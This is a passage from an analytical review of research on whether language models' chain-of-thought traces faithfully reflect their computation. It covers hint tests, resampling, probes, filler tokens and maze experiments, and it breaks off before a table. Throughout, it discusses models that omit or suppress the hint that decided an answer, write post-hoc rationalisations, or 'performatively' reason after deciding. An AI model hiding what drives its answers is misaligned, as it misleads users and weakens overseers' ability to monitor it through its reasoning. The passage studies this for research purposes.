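Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint, which appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and would omit most of it anyway. In either case, users who see only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

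A disclosure rate covers only one factor, so a trace that mentions the professor may still be wrong about everything else. The test also counts answers that switched for some reason other than the hint, since any edit to a prompt can change a close decision. Disclosure also depends on the kind of influence. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

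### From parallel computation to unfaithful text

Barez and colleagues argue that traces are unfaithful for a deeper reason, the way transformers compute. By a faithful explanation they mean a correct causal abstraction, a simplified model of the computation that keeps its causally important parts and the relations between them. They set four criteria:

- *Causal relevance*: the written steps matter, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the answer.
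- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the written reasoning and not on some other motive.
- *Completeness*: the trace discloses every critical factor.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning is correct by the standards of its field.

The last criterion, soundness, is odd because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it. Barez and colleagues notice this and say that soundness is not strictly required, but then describe the four criteria as jointly necessary.

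Their argument from architecture runs as follows:

1. A transformer processes information in many components at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, some attention heads may recall the answer as a fact while others connect it with the eight times table or work out the division.
2. A text presents one step after another, so it can capture at most one of these pathways.
3. To be concise and plausible, models write out a single pathway, even when others had a significant effect on the answer.
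4. Traces therefore typically leave out influential factors.
5. A faithful trace has to disclose all the critical factors.

It follows that traces are typically unfaithful, and Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on them as explanations without further checks.

The second premise is false as it stands. Although a text puts words in order, it can describe several pathways that ran at once, as in "I know this one from the eight times table, and dividing gives the same result". A weaker premise, that a short text can't describe everything that happens in a transformer, is true. But Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not mention every internal computation to be faithful, so the weaker premise doesn't establish their conclusion either.

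They need the third premise, that models leave out pathways that made a real difference, and parallel computation doesn't establish it. Suppose a model writes "24 ÷ 3 = 8, because 3 × 8 = 24". If the times table was one of three routes that contributed, the sentence is a true but partial summary. If the model recalled the answer and the times table played no part, the sentence is false. The computation is parallel in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by examining the particular computation.

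The argument also applies better to a single pass through the layers than to a long trace. Passes happen one after another, and when a later pass uses a remainder that an earlier one wrote down, the order of the text follows the order of the computation. Barez and colleagues discuss this view and agree that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task rather than assume it is always absent.

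They offer redundancy as another cause of unfaithfulness. A model may reach √144 = 12 by several routes, so it may still answer 12 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the trace. They count that line as causally irrelevant. But if the model switched to another route after the deletion, it may well have used the line before. A true report can therefore fail this criterion just because the model had another way to reach the answer.

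Observed cases support the paper's conclusion better than the architecture does. Besides the hint experiments, the paper describes traces that contradict themselves. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use 13 in the next step without comment and get the right perimeter. The trace doesn't show where the 13 came from. The paper also notes that much of the evidence about parallel pathways comes from smaller models such as Llama-2 7B.

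They argue that researchers trust traces too much. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 21.7% of them the method or safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. A few well-documented failures are enough to show that researchers who rely on traces this way need to check their accuracy, even if most traces are accurate.

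### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of this argument. They argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model has to compress and select to turn a distributed computation into linear text, so a trace can accurately reflect part of the reasoning without mentioning the hint. They conclude that omitting the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, but they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

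Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models, two from the Llama family and one Gemma, with questions from three collections. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed. They then ran further tests on the failed traces.

One test replaces the whole trace with three dots. A trace passes if the answer changes, which shows that the trace mattered to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed this test, and up to 60% did for the smaller Llama model with black squares. Another test trains the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checks whether its answer without a trace changes. For the same Llama model, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that passed. The Gemma model did better on the dots test than on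 the unlearning test, so the choice of test affects these results too.

To find out whether models could mention the hint if they had more opportunity, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 traces per question. If *n* of them end in the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor's opinion, it came close to 0.9 for Gemma at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the Llama models. With the other two hints it barely rose. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, improved with all three.

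Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness and attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. But they varied the number of traces, not their length, and faithful@k rises with k whenever any trace mentions the hint. A model that mentioned the hint in a random 13% of its traces would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, at k = 16. The curve would stay nearly flat if the model almost never mentioned the hint, so the rise does show that the model is able to, but this doesn't help a reader who has only one trace.

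Their last test asks whether the hint acts through the trace. Write p(x, c) for the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and trace c. Let x* be the prompt with the hint and c* the trace that the model writes in response to it. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x*, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c*) − p(x, c).

The indirect effect measures how a model's answer changes when a trace written with the hint is placed after a prompt without it. Using only traces that didn't mention the professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three collections. These traces therefore influenced the answer and didn't just justify a decision the model had already made. When the hint was metadata that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, and for Qwen-3-32B the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

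A trace can pass this test and still mislead. If someone inserted Claude 1.0's explanation of the Wayne Rooney sentence after a neutral prompt, its argument about American football and golf would probably make the answer "implausible" more likely. The explanation would affect the answer but still conceal why the model had started to argue that way. The tests with dots and with unlearning have the same limitation, because they measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it is a true account of how the model reached it.

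The model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

Their distinction is sound, but it justifies few of the omissions in the hint test. The test keeps only cases in which the model switched to the answer the hint suggested, so an explanation that omits the hint usually omits what decided the answer. A referee who was bribed to give a penalty may explain it by citing the rule, without saying anything false. On Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view, leaving out the bribe reduces faithfulness far more than leaving out one of several ways to calculate 24 ÷ 3.

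Barez and colleagues answer the objection in one sentence, saying that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness but that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. This doesn't address the distinction, although their classification of failures comes close to accepting it. They describe traces that hide a shortcut as "lossy, not false", and traces that rationalise a biased answer as actively misleading. The hint test alone can't show which kind a trace is. It helps to compare the trace with what the model writes without the hint, as Turpin and colleagues did, because a reason that reverses along with the hint is unlikely to be the real one.

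### Which steps mattered, according to readers

Even a trace that mentions every factor might not let a reader see which steps were important. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether other language models could pick out the important steps from the text. They defined a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(same final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | trace before the step).

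To estimate these probabilities, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, two sentences look equally important but had different effects. When the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

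Only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off were consequential. Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models to rate every step and scored each model on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Perfect agreement was impossible because the probabilities were themselves estimates, so they calculated a ceiling of roughly 0.6. The best model scored about a ninth of the ceiling on one group of mathematics problems and a sixth on another.

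Training the judges for this task helped, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. On the first group of problems, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 for traces with a wrong answer and only 0.065 to 0.10 for traces with a right one. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are easier partly because they often originate in the last step, which is easy to spot. The text contained much less information about which steps had led to a right answer.

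They also measured advantage in a version of the hint test. Qwen3-1.7B, this time with thinking on, judged 100 anecdotes whose readers strongly agreed that the author had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In the example they examine closely, the model was almost certain to give the hinted answer from the first step, and no step changed that, including any that mentioned the hint. A trace like this that mentioned the hint would pass the hint test, even though its reasoning made no difference to the answer.

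But a step can have a low advantage even if the model uses it. If a model writes "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" on every attempt and always answers 21, that line has zero advantage, although the next line needs the 147. Advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a reader can't learn from one trace. So the poor scores don't show that the words have an unusual meaning for the model.

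People did no better on a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple word problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, without randomness, to see whether its meaning changed. Then they showed 80 people with university degrees the trace and four of the earlier sentences, only one of which had changed the later sentence when removed, and asked them which one it was.

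Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. A background in science or experience with AI made no significant difference, but the source of the trace did. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen-3's.

Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language under very different rules from people, but one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. In a problem about a runner, the task was to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion would change a later one, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started with what it should find first. Many readers would instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the model could still find the 60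 metres in the question after that sentence was deleted. Deleting the "Hmm" sentence may have changed only the order in which the model went through the same facts, while "60 meters" kept its ordinary meaning. People might find it just as hard to predict how another person's working would change after such a deletion, but the study included no human-written text for comparison.

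## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers usually test whether a model uses the words in its trace by changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. If a model uses the line "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" in the ordinary way, changing the line must be able to affect what comes later, so the use condition requires causal dependence. But causal dependence isn't sufficient. Changing one of the shifted Catalan numbers changed the answer, even though the function never interpreted that number literally. An edit can also disturb a model just by making the text strange.

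A model may rely on a line of its reasoning even if editing that line doesn't change the answer, since it may reach the same answer another way after the edit.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Many later studies adapt the tests from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and questions from eight multiple-choice collections. The model reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked it to, and its traces averaged four sentences.

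In the truncation test, the researchers cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model to answer at that point. On three collections of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The test can't show how different content in the remaining sentences would have affected the answer.

In the error test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The altered number affected the model's working as its ordinary meaning predicts, at least until the model had to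 pick an option. But when an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the model may have read the error and rejected it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that a model that knows the right answer arguably should give it despite the faulty working, although the test would treat this as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the trace.

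The paraphrase test checks whether the choice of words carries hidden information. A model reworded the beginning of the trace, the original model continued from the reworded text, and accuracy stayed about the same. This counts against a code that depends on exact phrasing or punctuation. A code in the content could survive, because someone rewording the shifted Catalan numbers would leave the 24 unchanged.

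Lanham and colleagues also found that a trace can influence answers without improving them much. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than they did in any other question set except algebra. Smaller models often depended on their traces more than larger ones did.

### Resampling one sentence

Forcing an immediate answer misses sentences whose effect comes later. If a model decides on a good method in sentence 13 and carries it out over the next thirty sentences, it may be no better at answering right after sentence 13 than before. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. For each sentence S in a trace, they generated 100 continuations from just before S and compared them with continuations that kept S. They used only replacement sentences T that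 differed from S in meaning, as judged by a separate language model, and defined

importance(S) = D[ p(answer | T in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the distribution of answers.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten mathematics problems. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations or recalled facts, whereas forced answering had suggested that calculations matter most.

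In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. The chance rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. The model then calculated 419,430, found that this takes 19 bits, and noticed the conflict with 20. It eventually explained that the first 6 takes only three bits, because the leading zero in 0110 doesn't count. Forced answering did not detect the importance of sentence 13.

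The continuations shared everything before sentence 13, so the difference between them came from that sentence and what followed it. The model also carried out the plan in that sentence. This is some evidence that the use condition holds for sentences that state plans, whereas most of the earlier evidence concerned numbers. But the researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and left out sentences after it had settled on an answer, so their results provide little evidence about easy questions or the ends of traces.

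Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's importance. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that when researchers remove a sentence, reasoning models often write its content again later. The answer then stays the same because the idea came back. The paper measures how many interventions it takes to keep an idea out, and calculates importance only from continuations in which the idea never returns.

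### "True" and "decorative" steps

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to deal with redundancy by testing each step twice. Suppose a trace derives a result and then verifies it. Altering only the verification may not change the answer, because the derivation still supports it. So they also test the verification after altering everything before it. They alter steps by adding small random amounts to the numbers, then cut the trace short and ask the model for the final result.

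Write s for the step, C for the text before it, s′ and C′ for the altered versions, and y for the answer the model gives after the full trace. Then

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

Zhao and colleagues call steps with a real effect "true thinking" and steps with almost none "decorative". A score of 0.005 or less means that altering the step moved the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point, averaged over the two tests. On a standard set of math problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored in this range, along with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On harder competition problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. High and low scores alternated within the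 same trace.

Steps in which a model checks its own work can also score near zero. In a post about an earlier version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that 12% of these steps in a Qwen model and 21% in a Nemotron model scored below 0.005.

A low score does not establish that a step is "decorative". The researchers ask for the answer right after the step, so the score has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in forced answering. Early in a hard problem, the model may be unable to reach y whether or not the step is altered, and the step then scores near zero even if everything later builds on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. The alterations also change only numbers, so they are a poor test of sentences such as "let me try another method".

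A second experiment supports the label better. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked the model for the answer, accuracy stayed nearly the same, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. But a step that can be deleted from a finished trace can still have been useful when the model wrote it. In the divisor example, the last line would still give 21 if "1071 = 2 × 462 + 147" were deleted from the finished working, but the model needed the 147 to write the lines in between.

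Training on the shortened traces is a stronger test, because the model must then answer without the deleted kind of step. After this training, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens instead of 732 and still got 88% of the mathematics problems right. The reduction is a third, not the 66% given in the paper's abstract. So the model could do without a good part of its usual text, at least after more training.

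The researchers also changed whether a model relied on a step. They took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at an altered step that the 7-billion-parameter model had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, 55% of the model's correct answers became wrong, compared with 4% when they added a random vector of the same length. Reliance on a step therefore seems to correspond to something in the model's activations. But the researchers counted any wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that the model used the altered numbers as it normally would.

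### Answers present before the trace states them

Other studies compare the text with the model's internal activations. If a probe can read the final answer from the activations long before the text gives it, the text in between may have played no part in choosing that answer.

Cox and colleagues looked at the very last token before the reasoning starts. They used five ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a social act is acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

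| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC of the probe before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best where writing helped least. In the other four models, the AUC for logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.78.

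The researchers then steered the model towards the other answer by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it wrote. This often changed the answer, and did so more often than steering equally hard in an unrelated direction. In one example, the model first answered a question about Lionel Messi correctly. Under steering, it wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the opposite conclusion. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Since the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, some of the effect may have come from pushing the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

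In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They estimated the final answer at each point in a model's reasoning trace in three ways. A probe read it from the activations of all the tokens so far, the model itself had to answer immediately, and another language model read the text and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet. When the first two methods find the answer before the text reader does, that is a sign of what the researchers call performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were undecided.

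The probe's lead over the text reader was large on MMLU, where most questions test recall, and small on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On one history question, the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the model's eventual answer from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

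The study also bears on the dispute about "aha" moments. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 2.0% of the steps in those traces, and in 4.5% of the steps in the others. These remarks were therefore more common when the model was internally less certain, though the abstract's phrase "almost exclusively" overstates a twofold difference. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS the remarks tended to come before the jumps, and the results varied considerably with the length of the window.

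### The 61.9% figure

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning with the model's internal state at each step, using nine open-weight models and seven sets of questions. They measured the internal state with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get next-token probabilities. They counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

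Of the 168,302 mismatches the researchers classified, 58% were steps at which the answer's probability hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model writes after it has reached its answer.

That interpretation is doubtful for many of the steps. The logit lens is designed to read the next token, so the answer's probability can be low when a model that has just written its answer is about to write "so" or start a new line, even though its answer hasn't changed. The text measure can register an answer too early, because a trace that mentions the right answer as one possibility among several may already count as having reached it. In addition, 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without what the researchers call premature convergence, in which the probability settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. Premature convergence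 should be common among these steps if most of them came after an early decision.

Some of the results behind the average are also erratic. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 0.895 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 0.193 for the 14-billion one and 0.897 for the 32-billion one. It seems unlikely that the middle model reasons so differently from the other two, so the 61.9% figure probably reflects the method as well as the models. Two other ways of reading the activations mostly agreed with the logit lens, but that agreement doesn't resolve problems with the text measure.

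### Why an early answer need not make later steps idle

A model can hold an answer early and still change it if a later step reveals a mistake. Similarly, someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps the same answer, but would have changed it if the check had found one. A probe that finds the same answer before and after a written check therefore can't show whether the check could have changed the answer.

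*Reasoning Theater* describes a case in which an apparently settled answer changed. The question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's top answer was the one for Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as DeepSeek-R1 went through the options. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. If the researchers had stopped at 90%, they would have concluded that the remaining steps had no effect on the answer.

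When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, at most 20% of the correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though probes could predict those answers almost perfectly in advance. So the models could answer most of these questions without a written trace, but a misleading one could still change their answers.

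A successful probe may also have found something other than a decision. Cox and colleagues examined their probe directions and found general concepts such as "impossible", which predict the answer to a question about anachronisms. A model that represents a statement as impossible may not have chosen an answer yet.

To show that later steps don't affect the answer, researchers have to change those steps. Li and colleagues replaced the text of confabulated steps with text from elsewhere, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighbouring or random steps hurt accuracy more. These results are stronger evidence than the timing figures that many confabulated steps added nothing to the answer. They also report that accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut a trace at a confabulated step than at a random one, but this may be because confabulated steps tend to come later,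 so the cut leaves more of the trace.

When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU, where the questions are easy, while using 68% fewer tokens. Most of the text after that point therefore made no difference to whether the answer was right, although nobody could have told from the text alone which traces were the exceptions.

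### Sub-answers computed during writing

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite in small arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and the model writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, and made sure no sum in the test puzzles had appeared in training.

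Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probes on the puzzle itself recovered A at most 18–26% of the time. Once the model was writing, they reached 93–100%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. In puzzles with an extra variable that the answer didn't need, the probes never recovered its value reliably, so the model apparently didn't compute it.

The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on a second puzzle with different numbers and copied its internal states, one equation and four layers at a time, into the run on the first puzzle. Copying states from the written steps often made the model give the second puzzle's answer, while copying them from the puzzle statement had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the latest equation that contained the required value. For example, "B = 5" affected "A = 1 + 5", which affected "A =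 6".

This is stronger evidence than a change in the answer alone, because the researchers counted only changes to the specific answer expected from the copied states. It fits the use condition well. The title's claim of faithfulness is broader than the evidence supports, though. The puzzles used single digits, and three worked examples in the prompt showed the models exactly which lines to write, so the models had little opportunity to leave anything out.

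Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether dependence fades towards the end of a trace. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured

100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|,

where the margin is how far the right answer's score is above that of its best competitor. On school mathematics problems, the margin fell by about 96% for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and by 61% for Gemma-2-9B. On a set of logic puzzles called PrOntoQA, it fell by 84% for DeepSeek-Coder and 21% for Llama, but rose by 52% for Gemma, which still solved 99% of the puzzles. Corrupted reasoning made Gemma more confident of the right answer.

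Ye and colleagues report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the trace, where corrupting a step does the most harm and after which steps matter little. Their results are less uniform than that. On the logic puzzles, the most harmful step to corrupt for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder was the last of sixteen, so there were no later steps in which to see a decline. On the mathematics problems, it was step 5 or 6 of 8. They also acknowledge that when corrupting a late step does little harm, their method can't distinguish between the model not using that step and the earlier steps already being enough.

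### Where the results still disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the questions are. A model has less need of the written steps when it can answer in a single pass than when it must first work out intermediate results. The best evidence is the contrast between DeepSeek-R1's results on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, because the model and the measure stayed the same while the questions changed. Kudo and colleagues explain the difference between their results and Cox's earlier work in the same way. They argue that questions about sports need only knowledge, and that the probes did worse on logical deduction, where models have to work something out.

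Model size also matters, because a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could use a probe to read the answer from the full DeepSeek-R1 almost immediately. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the probe started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

The methods also measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Resampling gives no importance to a line that the model always writes, as with the advantage scores of Du and colleagues, but patching a number in that line could completely change the next line. A probe might find a good guess at the final answer before the model writes either line.

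Some findings remain unexplained. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy and the text reader's rose at different rates. The difference was 0.227 for GPT-OSS but only 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1, with the same questions and measure. The GPT-OSS traces have fewer steps, which makes the estimate noisier, but that may not explain the whole discrepancy between the models. Gemma's odd behaviour on the logic puzzles has no agreed explanation either.

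Results on ProsQA, a collection of planning puzzles, challenge the explanation by difficulty more directly. Writing a trace helps a lot on these puzzles, so the text and the activations should reach the answer together, but Li and colleagues found agreement of only 0.044 to 0.365. Across all their tasks, agreement tended to be lower where traces helped more (correlation −0.42). That correlation depends heavily on ProsQA and isn't statistically significant when they compare ranks instead of raw values. Flaws in the text measure could explain the low agreement on ProsQA, since a model may name the right destination in its trace long before settling on it.

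Difficulty alone may not explain the results on the arithmetic puzzles either. Adding 2 and 3 is easy for a model with 32 billion parameters, but before that model began writing its working, probes recovered the value of B from it only 67% of the time. For several other models, the figure was below 40%. The worked examples showed the sum being written out later, so the models may not have needed to compute it sooner. If so, when an answer appears in the activations depends on the format a model has learned to write in, as well as on how hard the question is.

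## Whether the ordinary meaning of the words does any work

An answer can depend on the written steps even if the model makes no use of what the words ordinarily mean. Each token brings another pass through the layers, and a model might benefit from the extra passes whatever the tokens are. To separate this effect from that of the content, researchers replace the written steps with other text. In the divisor example, they could replace the three lines of working with a row of dots of the same length, which keeps the extra passes but removes the content. They could also use the working for a different pair of numbers, which looks right but is irrelevant to the question. If the model does as well with these replacements as with the real working, it didn't need the content.

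Researchers who change the trace of a finished model learn what that model uses. If they change the traces in the training data instead, they learn what a model doesn't need once it has adapted to such text.

### Dots instead of working

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to compute with dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of twelve strings, the model got 66% right when it had to answer at once, which is close to guessing, and 100% when there was a row of dots between the question and the answer.

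Dots can help because each one has its own position in the residual stream. Pfau and colleagues propose that attention in one layer could bring two strings from the list to a dot's position, where the layer can add them. The next layer then searches for a third string that completes the sum, and the position of the answer checks whether any dot found one. To test whether the dots held useful results, the researchers retrained only the model's last attention layer to answer with fewer dots, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

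The model learned this only from particular training data. Half of its ten million examples included written working that listed the sum of every pair, with no step depending on an earlier one. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When they used written working closer to how people reason, with later steps building on earlier results, the dots gave no benefit in eight of nine runs. So the content of the written examples mattered during training, although the trained model did not need it.

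Dots can't replace all written working. They add parallel computation but don't pass a result from one step to the next, as the written 147 does. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies an idealised kind of transformer on parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones. It proves that written working needs a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string, while the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in that length.

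In 2024, Pfau and colleagues reported that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots on common benchmarks. Some newer models do gain, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2's accuracy at adding two numbers it had to recall rose from 27.3% to 35.6% when 50 counting tokens followed the question, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. The same tokens gave no benefit when placed before the question, as one would expect if the model uses the tokens' positions to work on the question.

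However, different kinds of meaningless tokens have different effects. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds on Qwen3-235B. Every kind helped the model count variables. On four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while the names of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. None of the substitutes worked as well as ordinary written reasoning.

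Developers can also train a model to write its reasoning trace in tokens that never had a dictionary meaning, as *Thinking Without Words* (2026) does with a set of abstract tokens. A model can therefore benefit from tokens that mean nothing to a reader, but none of these experiments shows what it does with English when English is available.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on traces whose content was wrong for the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues cite these maze experiments when arguing against treating traces as thoughts. The model has to find a path from a start cell to a goal cell in a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls.

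The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell it reaches a score,

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it and opens its free neighbours. Each operation produces one line of the trace. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line "create 1 4 c1 c2" opens cell (1, 4), which is one step from the start and two from the goal.

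Because every line has an exact meaning, a program can check the whole trace. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker replays the operations and keeps its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects a trace for any one of these mistakes: entering a wall, opening a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closing a cell that was never open, never reaching the goal, or giving a final path that differs from the one the trace implies.

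The researchers used the design of a small Qwen model, reduced its vocabulary to 944 tokens and started from random weights. They trained some copies on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, and others on the same mazes with the traces shuffled, so that each maze was followed by the trace for a different maze and then its own correct path. They trained another copy on mazes and paths alone. They tested the models on five types of maze. Three have no loops (Wilson, Kruskal and DFS), and two resemble caves (Drunkard's Walk and the type used for an earlier model called Searchformer). The table gives the percentage of correct paths and, in brackets, the percentage of those that followed a valid trace.

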